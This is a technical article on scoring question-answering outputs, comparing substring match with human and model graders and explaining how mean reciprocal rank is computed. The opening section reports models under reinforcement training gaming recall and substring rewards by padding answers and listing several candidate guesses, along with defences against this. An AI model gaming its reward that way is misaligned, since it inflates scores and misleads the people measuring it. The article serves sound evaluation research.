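Sun and colleagues then changed the reward to token F1. They don't report how long the answers had become or how much the first reward reduced accuracy, so their account shows that the reward caused a problem but not how large it was.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, compared three rewards for a similar task. Their first was word recall, which, like substring match, doesn't charge for extra words. The model learned to add a lot of irrelevant information, and its answers got much longer. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

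penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8

The answers got much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing candidates within the limit. If the formula counts words, a one-word reference answer allows eight words without penalty, enough for eight one-word guesses. In the Italian example, a single guess would earn an expected 0.05, and naming eight regions would earn an expected 0.40. Naming all twenty would earn 0.74, after a penalty of 0.26. An answer that contains the reference earns at least 0.2, however long it is.

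The third reward came from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which marked each answer 0 or 1. It beat the other two rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points, and Wu and colleagues adopted it. The same judge appears to have provided both the reward and the scores in this comparison, so the model may have gained part of the margin by learning what that judge accepts. The paper's main results also use word recall, the measure the model had learned to inflate in the first experiment. Training with the judge creates less incentive to pad answers, but the recall figures alone can't show that the model doesn't pad them.

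Later work found the same weakness in rewards for long answers. Developers often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and a model grader checks which points are present. The usual reward is the weighted share of points covered, so irrelevant or false material doesn't lower the score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) splits each answer into units and measures the share that are both necessary and factually correct. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of that share and the rubric coverage, which applies the idea behind token F1 to pieces of content instead of words.

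*GRASP* combines several defences. It scores only the last marked answer, uses token F1, and limits the answer reward to 0.25 if a response has more than ten opening or closing answer tags.

Longer answers after training don't prove that a model is gaming the score. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model whose reward couldn't distinguish some short answers from versions with one added word. After training with one version of that reward, 17.5% of the model's answers contained the reference answer plus other words, up from 2.0% before training. A typical case was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of these longer answers and classed only 1.2% as hedged.

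With another version of the reward, the average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6% and token F1 from 39.5% to 29.1%, but the share of answers the grader accepted barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. Token F1 reduces the credit for listing several answers, but it also lowers the score for harmless additions like these.

False credit may be rare in the outputs of a model that was never trained on substring match, because its training didn't specifically reward listing candidate answers. An error rate measured on those outputs doesn't carry over to a model trained on the score, because training changes the model's outputs. Prompt selection can have a similar but smaller effect. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest substring score, that prompt may be the one that makes the model mention the most candidates. In either case,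 the evaluator should rescore a sample with a method not used in the training or selection, and compare answer lengths from before and after that step.

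## How often substring match disagrees with human graders

Comparisons with human grades mostly show that substring match underrates models, despite the earlier examples of false credit. On ordinary factual questions, it rejects many more right answers than it accepts wrong ones.

### EVOUNA: five systems graded by hand

In the most detailed comparison, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) put factual questions to five systems and graded every answer by hand. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set from quiz websites. They dropped questions whose answers change over time or whose reference answers were badly broken, which left 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They named the graded answers EVOUNA.

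Four of the systems were language models: GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which could search the web. Their answers averaged between 31 and 50 tokens, and the researchers scored them by substring match. The fifth system, DPR + FiD, retrieves 100 passages and writes an answer from them, averaging about five tokens. The researchers scored it by exact match.

The paper's own authors did the grading. They judged only the direct answer and ignored any explanation after it, even if the explanation was false. They graded against the reference answers even when those were factually wrong. A second person regraded 500 answers from each system on each dataset and agreed with the first grader on 95.5% to 96.8% of the Natural Questions answers.

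### Splitting the disagreements into two kinds of error

On Natural Questions, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 73.0% by human grades and 57.9% by substring match. The gap of 15.1 points understates the number of misgraded answers, because false credits cancel some of the false rejections. But the paper also reports how often the two agreed on individual answers, which was 80.3% of the time. That is enough to recover both errors, counted in points (percent of all answers):

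false rejections + false credits = 100 − 80.3 = 19.7

false rejections − false credits = 73.0 − 57.9 = 15.1

Adding the two lines and halving the sum shows that substring match rejected 17.4% of the 3,020 answers (about 525) even though they were right. The remaining disagreements, 2.3% of answers (about 70), were wrong answers that it accepted. The same calculation works for the other language models.

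| Dataset and system | Humans | Substring match | Agreement | False rejections | False credits | Wrong answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 84.8 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Natural Questions, ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 80.3 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 8.5% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 82.5 | 17.25 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| Natural Questions, Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 82.3 | 16.1 | 1.6 | 8.0% |
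| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 92.3 | 7.55 | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA, ChatGPT-3.5 | 84.45 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 91.1 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 4.1% |
| TriviaQA, Bing Chat | 89.6 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 10.6% |

The published inputs are rounded, so each derived error could be off by about 0.1 point. This matters only for the smallest entries.

The paper's F1 figures are consistent with these disagreement rates. F1 equals one minus the disagreements divided by the sum of the substring-match and human scores. For ChatGPT-3.5 that is 1 − 19.7/130.9, or 84.9%, which matches the published value. The other seven rows agree to about a tenth of a point. Precision checks how the disagreements split between wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, which F1 doesn't. If 2.3 of ChatGPT-3.5's 57.9 points came from wrong answers, then 96.0% of the accepted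 answers were right, as the paper reports.

Another table in the paper lists different human scores, including 63.0 for ChatGPT-3.5. That score can't be the right one for this calculation, because it would imply a precision of about 87%.

In these outputs, substring match was mostly too strict, though it is supposed to be lenient. It marked 20% to 24% of the right answers wrong on Natural Questions and 9% to 10% on TriviaQA. TriviaQA's long lists of aliases probably explain much of the difference.

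False credits are few overall, but not negligible among wrong answers. Substring match accepted about 8.5% of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers on Natural Questions, compared with 0.6% of GPT-3.5's. The same person graded both systems, so the gap can't be due to a difference between graders. Some of the 2.3 points of false credit may still be grading errors, since two people disagreed on 4.4% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers.

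Substring match also rejected 23.8% of ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers on Natural Questions. At these two error rates, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers would cancel out at a true accuracy of 26%. On a harder benchmark, where true accuracy was below 26%, substring match would overstate it.

### Whether the ranking survives

Human graders scored ChatGPT-3.5 above DPR + FiD on Natural Questions, 73.0 to 68.9, but its automatic score was lower, 57.9 to 59.2. The automatic scores used substring match for ChatGPT-3.5 and exact match for DPR + FiD. Using substring match for both could not have reduced DPR + FiD's lead, because any answer that passes exact match also passes substring match under the same normalisation.

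A more likely cause is that the two systems lost different amounts to false rejection. By the same arithmetic, DPR + FiD lost 10.0 points and ChatGPT-3.5 lost 17.4. DPR + FiD had probably learned in training to phrase its answers as the dataset does, while ChatGPT-3.5 probably had not.

On both datasets, the four language models ranked in the same order under substring match as under human grading, but the gaps between them differed. On Natural Questions, Bing Chat led GPT-4 by 1.1 points according to the human graders and by 3.6 according to substring match. Substring match ranked models reasonably well when they wrote in a similar style, and less well when their styles differed.

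### Exact match, word recall and the first model judges

Exact match does far worse on answers written as sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from twelve systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it or whether it was a reference answer. They could look things up, and a third person settled disagreements.

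InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grades with no examples in the prompt. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human grades, the best human-graded result of the twelve. EMDR², which had the highest exact-match score at 53.2%, scored 73.1% by human grades.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested three automatic judges, which sometimes accepted wrong answers that sounded right. InstructGPT, prompted without examples, gave 86 wrong answers, 47 of which contained claims that the graders couldn't trace to any source. A judge based on InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47. BEM, a smaller model trained to recognise equivalent answers, accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

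In EVOUNA, a GPT-3.5 judge was not consistently better than substring match. On Natural Questions, it agreed with the human graders on 82.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers, slightly more than substring match, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's, compared with 82.3% for substring match. Answer length was part of the problem, as the judge was right about 90% of the time on answers of up to 35 tokens and 40% of the time on the longest ones.

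*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared scorers on 1,200 answers from four models, of which human graders accepted 961. It measured how well each scorer's marks tracked the human grades, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation:

| Scorer | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
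| Token F1 | 0.47 |
| Substring match | 0.53 |
| Word recall | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 |

Word recall agreed with human graders more closely than substring match did, presumably because it ignores word order. Part of its lead may come from the choice of statistic, since recall can take values between 0 and 1 while substring match has only two possible scores. Under Kendall's correlation, which handles ties differently, the lead shrinks from about 0.08 to 0.03. Recall also gave wrong answers an average score of 0.23, because a wrong answer often shares a word or two with the right one.

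The models in that study always had a passage containing the answer in their prompt, so they gave few wrong answers. The study therefore provides stronger evidence on how often substring match rejects correct answers than on how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Why right answers get rejected

All the outputs in this table are correct but fail a substring test with the usual normalisation. The first six adapt examples from the three 2023 papers.

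| Cause | Reference answer | Right output that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Another form of a name | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Part of a name | Leonardo da Vinci | "Leonardo painted it." |
| Date order | 8 September 2010 | "It came out on September 8, 2010." |
| Number word | 4 seasons | "It ran for four seasons." |
| Less detail | July 4, 1960 | "In 1960" |
| Words in between | between 1881 and 1885 | "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" |
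| Inflection | Москва (Moscow) | "в Москве" ("in Moscow") |
| Transliteration | Tchaikovsky | "Chaikovsky" |

Some of these failures occur only when the reference answer is more detailed than the output. If the reference is "1960" and the output is "July 4, 1960", substring match accepts it. Dataset makers can avoid some false rejections by storing the shortest reference that is still specific enough, though short references make the accidental matches described earlier more likely.

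Aliases and a few conversion rules handle names, dates and number words, but they help less with paraphrases. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 scoring errors per system on Natural Questions. For GPT-4, 60 were paraphrases, 12 were synonyms, 12 were changes of structure such as date order, and 10 were partial matches. The remaining 6 were wrong answers marked correct. For ChatGPT-3.5, synonyms were the largest group, with 37.

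Other right answers fail because of the dataset. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. About half meant the same as a reference answer, 15.0% were more or less detailed, and 20.6% came from questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly. Another 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. For example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", but the right answer was "Mestizos". Searching for the reference answer inside a longer output doesn't fix any of these dataset problems.

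Only 10.1% of the 493 were explanatory sentences that contained the exact reference answer, the one group that substring match is sure to mark correct. Most of the twelve systems wrote short answers. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, where the models wrote more, "more elaborate answers" made up 61% of the correct answers with a low token F1. The advantage of substring match over exact match therefore depends heavily on output length.

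A reference answer written as a regular expression can match more variation than a fixed string, because one pattern can allow several spellings or date formats. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their test on 444 older questions with reference answers of this kind. The pattern-matching scores were still 9.9 points lower than human grades on average, but the ranking of the systems was the same, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

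Inflection and transliteration make the problem worse outside English. In Russian, "в Париже" ("in Paris") passes because it contains "Париж", but "в Москве" ("in Moscow") fails because the case ending replaces the last letter of "Москва". To prevent this, a list of aliases would need every case form of every name.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, reports both substring match and the verdicts of a model judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 3,471 responses per model. Substring match was stricter than the judge, which accepts paraphrases and other transliterations. For example, the judge accepts both "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" as the founder of the Maratha Empire. But it fails any response in a different language from the question.

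### Results on current models

In a pilot study reported in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B on questions from three standard datasets. Human graders found 115 of the held-out answers right and 26 wrong. Substring match rejected 19 of the right answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones. Exact match rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones.

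Substring match would score these answers at 69.5%, while their true accuracy is 81.6%. It is still too strict with newer models, as EVOUNA found with earlier ones. The false-credit rate is much less certain, because 2 out of 26 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

Feng and colleagues also regraded part of EVOUNA by looking up the facts instead of comparing answers with the references. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled wrong in EVOUNA are factually right, while about 4% of those labelled right are wrong. The 2023 human grades were therefore too strict for measuring whether an answer is true. The table below shows how the scorers performed against the new labels. For scorers that give partial marks, the columns show the average credit given to wrong answers and the average credit withheld from right ones.

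| Scorer | Wrong answers credited | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Substring match | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The model judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made fewer errors of both kinds than substring match, which model judges in 2023 did not reliably do. FactForm, the researchers' own method, accepts any answer that matches a reference answer and otherwise has the model consult evidence retrieved from Wikipedia. This is why it rejects so few right answers, though it credits slightly more wrong answers than substring match does.

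These percentages come from a sample balanced by dataset, system and original label, so they may not hold for EVOUNA as a whole. The answers also still come from the 2023 systems.

A judge that sees only the reference answers tends to give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Among the answers used to develop FactForm, 26 were factually right but marked wrong in EVOUNA. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for judges given retrieved facts. When substring match and a references-only judge both mark an answer wrong, the answer may still be correct but use an alias missing from the references.

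Tests of long-term memory, in which a model has to recall details from earlier conversations or documents, show a similar gap. In one condition, *RENDER* (2026) reports a score of 38.5% by substring match and 50.5% by a model judge, based on 4,500 answers from nine models. Exact match after normalisation gave 38.6%. Since allowing extra words made almost no difference, the 12-point gap probably came from different wording rather than long answers.

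Across the 13,500 answers in that group of conditions, substring match and the judge agreed 87.2% of the time. If they agreed about as often in this one condition, and if the judge was right, the arithmetic used for EVOUNA implies that substring match wrongly rejected 12.4% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.4%. The judge is not a human grader, though, and some of the difference could come from the judge accepting wrong answers.

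In *NeuroState-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reviewers checked a sample of answers that an automatic matcher had scored. They confirmed all 97 that it had accepted. Of the 96 that it had rejected, they found 45 (47%) right, 36 wrong and 15 unclear. The sample deliberately included many rejected answers, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

Substring match is poorly suited to questions a model should decline to answer, because a model can decline in many ways. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory over long conversations with images, and for one type of question it removes all the evidence, so the right response is to decline. If the reference answer were "not mentioned", substring match would mark "You never told me that" as wrong.

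### Where the balance tips towards false credit

*CMI-Mem* (2026), a method for managing a model's memory, replaced substring match with a model judge on most tasks of an existing benchmark, for reasons that varied by task. On document questions, substring match could miss paraphrases. On questions about facts that had since changed, it inflated scores because outdated facts matched by accident. On a group of classification tasks, exact match gave every model zero and substring match was too lenient. Substring match can therefore score some tasks in a benchmark too low and others too high, and the overall average may hide these errors.

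The amount of false credit also depends on how graders treat extra claims. EVOUNA's graders ignored them. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, separating right answers with accurate extra information from right answers with a false or unsupported claim. It ranks the second kind below incomplete answers. Substring match gives both kinds of right answer a 1 whenever the reference answer appears.

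Telling these two classes apart is hard even for a metric designed to do it. The researchers' metric, which estimates whether each answer implies the other, ranked an exact answer above an invalid one 98% of the time, but ranked an answer with accurate additions above one with false additions only 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

If the evaluator knows which wrong answer to expect, a plain string rule can do better. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) studies questions where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Its scorer searches for both candidate answers and labels each output as containing the first, the second, both or neither, so an output that names both doesn't earn a point. On 100 outputs per dataset, the shares of the four labels closely matched those from a model judge that hadn't seen the string results. This supports using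 the rule to compare averages, though the two may have disagreed on individual outputs.

The largest recorded inflation comes from a system trained on substring-match labels. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a component that learned from these labels to choose among candidate answers, and after training it tended to choose long candidates that list several names. Under a stricter rule, the system's score with one model fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the baselines moved by only a few points. Of the answers that substring match had counted as correct, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain reader without the component.

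## How to compute mean reciprocal rank for a masked token

Substring match scores each answer 1 or 0. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) instead gives partial credit based on how high a masked language model ranks the correct token.

Mean reciprocal rank has been used in question answering since 1999, when TREC, a series of text-search evaluations, added a question-answering track. NIST's *Overview* describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of question-answering systems that were not tied to one subject. Voorhees (1999) reported on the first year in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*. Each system returned up to five ranked text snippets per question. According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, the score for each question was the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct snippet, or 0 if none was correct.

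Twenty years later, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) applied a ranking test to BERT and other models. Its benchmark, LAMA, turns stored facts into cloze prompts such as "Dante was born in ____." The paper reports precision at k (P@k), which equals Hit@k when there is only one correct token. Its main results use P@1, which is ordinary accuracy.

Some later tests of masked models also use MRR. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) hid the first word of sentences such as "____ bananas are healthy" and checked how high BERT ranked "all", "most" and "some". *LakotaBERT* (Parankusham, Rizk and Santosh, 2025) reports MRR for a model of Lakota, an endangered Sioux language.

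### The formulas

reciprocal rank = 1 / rank of the correct token

MRR = sum of the reciprocal ranks / number of items

MRR@k = the same average, with 0 for every item whose correct token is outside the top k

Suppose a model ranks the correct token 1st, 2nd, 4th and 50th on four prompts. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02. If the ranking covers the full vocabulary, MRR is 1.77 / 4 = 0.4425. If it covers only the top five guesses, the fourth prompt scores 0 and MRR@5 is 1.75 / 4 = 0.4375. MRR@1 is 0.25, the same as accuracy.

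Published hit rates put bounds on an unreported MRR. On LAMA's facts from Wikidata, Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large ranked the correct token first 32.3% of the time, in the top ten about 60% of the time, and in the top 100 about 80% of the time. MRR would be between 0.35, if every remaining token had the worst rank in its range, and 0.48, if every one had the best (2nd, 11th or 101st).

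### How deep the list goes and what a miss scores

Software often returns only the model's top few guesses. Hugging Face's fill-in-the-blank function returns five by default, so an evaluator who keeps that setting is computing MRR@5, even if they don't label it that way. The evaluator then has to decide how to handle items whose correct token isn't among the guesses returned.

| Treatment of the four items | Average |
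|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, rank 50 scores 1/50 | 0.4425 |
| Top five, a miss scores 0 | 0.4375 |
| Top five, a miss counts as rank 6 | 0.479 |
| Top five, a miss drops out of the average | 0.583 |
| Top three, a miss scores 0 | 0.375 |

Scoring a miss as 0 is the usual rule. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state it in *StepFinder* for MRR@3, which they use to grade lists of suspected faulty steps in AI agent logs. Leaving misses out of the average is a bad choice because a model can then score higher by missing its hardest items altogether.

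Cutting the list off at rank k usually lowers MRR only slightly. A missed token ranks k + 1 at best, so the full-vocabulary MRR can exceed MRR@k by at most the share of misses divided by k + 1. With one miss in four and k = 5, that limit is 0.042, and the actual difference above was 0.005.

The treatment of misses can matter much more. For the word "all", Apidianaki and Garí Soler report that BERT-base has an MRR of 0.203 on one set of prompts and ranks the word in the top ten for 79.6% of them. If 0.203 were an average over only the prompts with a top-ten hit, counting the rest as zeros would lower it to 0.162. TREC published the number of questions without a correct response next to each MRR, which is a good practice to copy.

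The average can give equal weight to each item or to each group of items. Petroni and colleagues averaged within each relation, such as place of birth, and then across relations. On one part of LAMA, BERT-large got 16.1% of 2,937 birthplaces right, 1.4% of 1,825 birth dates and 14.0% of 765 places of death. The mean of these three percentages is 10.5%, the published figure, whereas an average over all 5,527 facts would be 11.0%. MRR can be averaged in the same two ways, and the gap between the results grows when the groups differ more in size and difficulty.

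### Ties

The quickest way to find a rank is to count the tokens that score higher than the correct token and add one. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) defines MRR this way for a different task, finding the internal feature of a model that matches a concept. When other items tie with the correct one, this rule ranks the correct one first among them.

A scorer that gives every token the same score therefore gets a perfect MRR of 1.0, because no token scores strictly higher than the correct one, so the correct token has rank 1 on every item. The table shows the MRR of this scorer under other tie rules, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

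| Position given to the correct token | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| First in the tied group | 1 | 1.0 |
| Middle of the tied group | 15,000.5 | 0.00007 |
| Last in the tied group | 30,000 | 0.00003 |

This probably didn't affect the scores in *Atlas-Alignment*, where one weak method got an MRR of only 0.03 under the same rule. But a broken model can trigger it. If the computation overflows, the logits may all become "not a number", a special value that makes every comparison false. The count of higher scores is then zero, so the model gets 1.0 despite producing no usable output.

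Working models produce smaller ties through rounding. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI hardware, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 12.01 and 12.02 both become 12. Rounding scores by hand also creates ties. Petroni and colleagues print BERT-large's guesses for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti to one decimal place, with Rome first and Florence second, both at −1.8. Florence, the right answer, scores 0.5 by the printed order but 1 when the strictly-higher rule is applied to the printed numbers.

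It is safer to compute ranks from logits in full precision and to give the correct token the middle position in its tied group. An evaluator can also compute MRR twice, placing the correct token first in its tied group and then last. If the two results differ visibly, ties are affecting the score.

### The whole vocabulary or a shorter list of candidates

The evaluator ranks the correct token against every other candidate, including ones of the wrong kind. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ____", BERT-large's top five predictions in the LAMA paper were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The reference answer, "Philippines", ranks second, so it scores 0.5. If the evaluator ranks only country names, "Philippines" ranks first and scores 1, even though the model's output is the same.

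Random guessing also scores higher on a shorter list. As Puri and colleagues note, a random ranking of n candidates has an expected MRR of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n.

| Candidates | Expected MRR of a random ranking |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0004 |
| 21,000 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.52 |

An MRR of 0.5 is thus a strong result on BERT's vocabulary and slightly worse than chance on a four-option test.

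Ranking the full vocabulary shows whether the model would produce the answer without being given options, while ranking a restricted list shows whether it can distinguish the answer from plausible alternatives. Petroni and colleagues restricted the candidates for a different reason, to compare models fairly. The correct token has more competitors in a larger vocabulary, and one of their models, ELMo, had about 800,000 tokens, far more than BERT. They therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 case-sensitive tokens shared by all the vocabularies.

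None of this corrects for a lopsided set of answers. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is on, so a program that always ranks Antarctica first gets an MRR of at least 0.72 on those questions. Across the Wikidata facts, a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and ranks answers by how common they are for each relation reached a P@1 of 22.0%, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large.

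### Several correct answers

BERT-large's top five predictions for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ____" were India, Uganda, Tanzania, China and Pakistan. Suppose all five are correct and the dataset has a separate item for each. If each item accepts only its own answer, their reciprocal ranks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the mean is 0.457. No model can score higher on these five items, because only one token can hold each rank.

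Petroni and colleagues dealt with this by removing the other valid answers in their data from the list before ranking the one being tested. Each of the five countries then ranks first, so the mean reciprocal rank is 1. TREC instead scored each question once, using the highest-ranked correct answer, which also gives 1 here.

The two rules give different scores when a model ranks only some of the correct answers highly. Suppose a question has two correct answers, at ranks 1 and 100. Under TREC's rule, the question scores 1. With deletion, the first answer scores 1 and the second moves up to rank 99 and scores 1/99, for a mean of 0.505. TREC's rule suits a test of whether the model can give at least one correct answer, while deletion suits a test of whether it can give all of them.

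Either rule works only for answers on the stored list. Wiland and colleagues criticise LAMA for expecting "Poland" as the country that borders Germany and counting "Denmark" as an error. This will happen whenever the data doesn't list Denmark, or when someone reuses the prompts without the deletion step.

For open-ended properties, a complete list of correct answers may be impossible. Apidianaki and Garí Soler asked BERT to complete sentences such as "mittens are generally ____". The stored answers were "knitted" and "colourful", but BERT's guesses included "white", "thick" and "short". The nouns had 3.12 stored properties on average, and accuracy still rose when the researchers accepted dictionary synonyms, such as "deadly" for "lethal". Two linguistics postgraduates who judged the guesses reached only fair agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In such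 a test, part of any shortfall in MRR comes from gaps in the reference list.

### Case and spelling

In a case-sensitive vocabulary, "Pope" and "pope" are different tokens, so each has its own rank. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of ____", BERT-large ranked "cardinal" first, "Pope" second and "pope" third. The reference answer was "pope", so the item's reciprocal rank is 1/3. If the scorer ignores case, the first match is at rank 2 and the reciprocal rank is 1/2.

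If the scoring ignores case, it should also merge the duplicates. Otherwise "Pope" and "pope" still take up two places, and "President", in fourth place, scores 1/4 instead of 1/3. But merging also conflates words whose meaning depends on the capital, such as "Turkey" and "turkey".

Differences in spelling and word form have the same effect, and ignoring case doesn't help with them. For an Australian politician's party, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and the reference answer, "Labor", fifth, so the item scores 0.2. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", it ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third. An evaluator who wants to accept such variants should list them as alternative answers before running the model, and use the same list for every model.

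### A leading space can turn 1 into 0

*LakotaBERT* prints the model's five guesses for one blank. The original sentence was "Makhá kin kablüpi" ("They pulverized the ground"), with "kin" hidden.

| Rank | Token | Probability | Sentence with the token filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " kin" | 0.4745 | Makhá kin kablüpi |
| 2 | "ta" | 0.2008 | Makháta kablüpi |
| 3 | "takiya" | 0.1454 | Makhátakiya kablüpi |
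| 4 | "the" | 0.0185 | Makháthe kablüpi |
| 5 | "ya" | 0.0084 | Makháya kablüpi |

The model's first guess is right, so the item should score 1. But the token is " kin", with a leading space. A scorer that compares it with the stored answer "kin" as raw strings finds no match, and none of the other four guesses matches either, so the item scores 0. If the same mismatch affects every item, a model that got everything right can score 0 on the whole test. If only some tokens have the space, the score is wrong but looks plausible.

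Searching the full vocabulary can hide the mistake. If the vocabulary also has a token "kin" without the space, the scorer will find it below fifth place and record a reciprocal rank of at most 1/6. But that is a different token, which would attach "kin" to the end of the previous word.

Deleting spaces from both strings fixes the score for this item but can give credit to wrong guesses on others. The fourth guess, "the", has no leading space because it continues "Makhá" into "Makháthe". If the reference answer were the separate word "the", a scorer that strips spaces would wrongly give this guess a reciprocal rank of 0.25. BERT instead marks pieces that continue a word, by putting two hash signs in front of them, so a scorer that strips the signs makes the same error.

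The reliable method is to compare token numbers. The evaluator tokenises the complete sentence with the answer in place, finds the number of the token where the blank will be, and looks up that number's rank among the model's predictions. In the LakotaBERT vocabulary, " kin" is token 270. This method also avoids trouble with accented letters, as long as the evaluator stores the whole sentence in the form the tokenizer expects. An accented letter can be stored either as one character or as a letter plus a separate accent.

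### Answers that don't fit in one blank

A word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "Togo" in the case-sensitive BERT, has no rank in a single blank. Petroni and colleagues used only facts with single-token answers. Decoding several tokens requires further settings, such as how many partial answers to keep and how to correct for length, and they argued that these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

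Dropping facts whose answers span multiple tokens probably makes MRR overstate how well the model would do on the original set. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so the remaining answers tend to be common names, which appear more often in training data.

A single-token rule also drops different facts for different models. Of the 194 country names that Wiland and colleagues checked, the rule would discard 32% for the case-sensitive BERT, 27% for the version that ignores case, and 88% for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. RoBERTa's figure may be so high partly because its vocabulary has many words as one token only when a space comes first.

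They also counted how many of LAMA's own facts two newer models would lose, although LAMA had already removed answers that were too long for its original models.

| Relation | Lost for XLM-RoBERTa | Lost for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a place | 30.9% | 45.1% |
| Capital of a country or region | 45.8% | 89.8% |
| Instrument a musician plays | 58.7% | 100% |
| Mean over all relations | 31.7% | 62.9% |

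Suppose both models have an MRR of 0.5 on the facts that remain. These scores average over different sets of facts, and RoBERTa's set is about half the size of XLM-RoBERTa's. Counting the lost facts as zeros would give XLM-RoBERTa 0.34 and RoBERTa 0.19. Both averages would then cover the same facts, but much of the difference between them would reflect how the tokenizers split words.

An evaluator can make the comparison fair by keeping only the facts that every model can answer in one token, as LAMA does with its shared vocabulary. But each added model shrinks the test and can force the evaluator to rescore all the earlier models.

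### Several blanks, or whole statements

*X-FACTR* (Jiang et al., 2020), a test of factual knowledge in many languages, uses the first workaround. It puts several blanks in the prompt and has the model fill them all. If the model fills two blanks independently, it may combine parts of different names, such as "Los York". Filling them one after the other lets the second token depend on the first.

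The evaluator also has to choose the number of blanks. Using the length of the reference answer gives the model a hint, and trying several lengths requires a rule for comparing a one-token answer with a three-token one. Multiplying probabilities favours short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Ranking every possible answer is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token answers. In practice the search returns a short list of candidates, so the result is an MRR@k that depends on the search settings.

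BEAR, the benchmark from Wiland and colleagues, has no blank at all. It inserts each of a fixed set of answers into the sentence and ranks the complete statements by the likelihood the model assigns to them. Their example for the capital of Uganda gives these log-likelihoods:

| Statement | Log-likelihood | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 2 |
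| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 3 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 4 |

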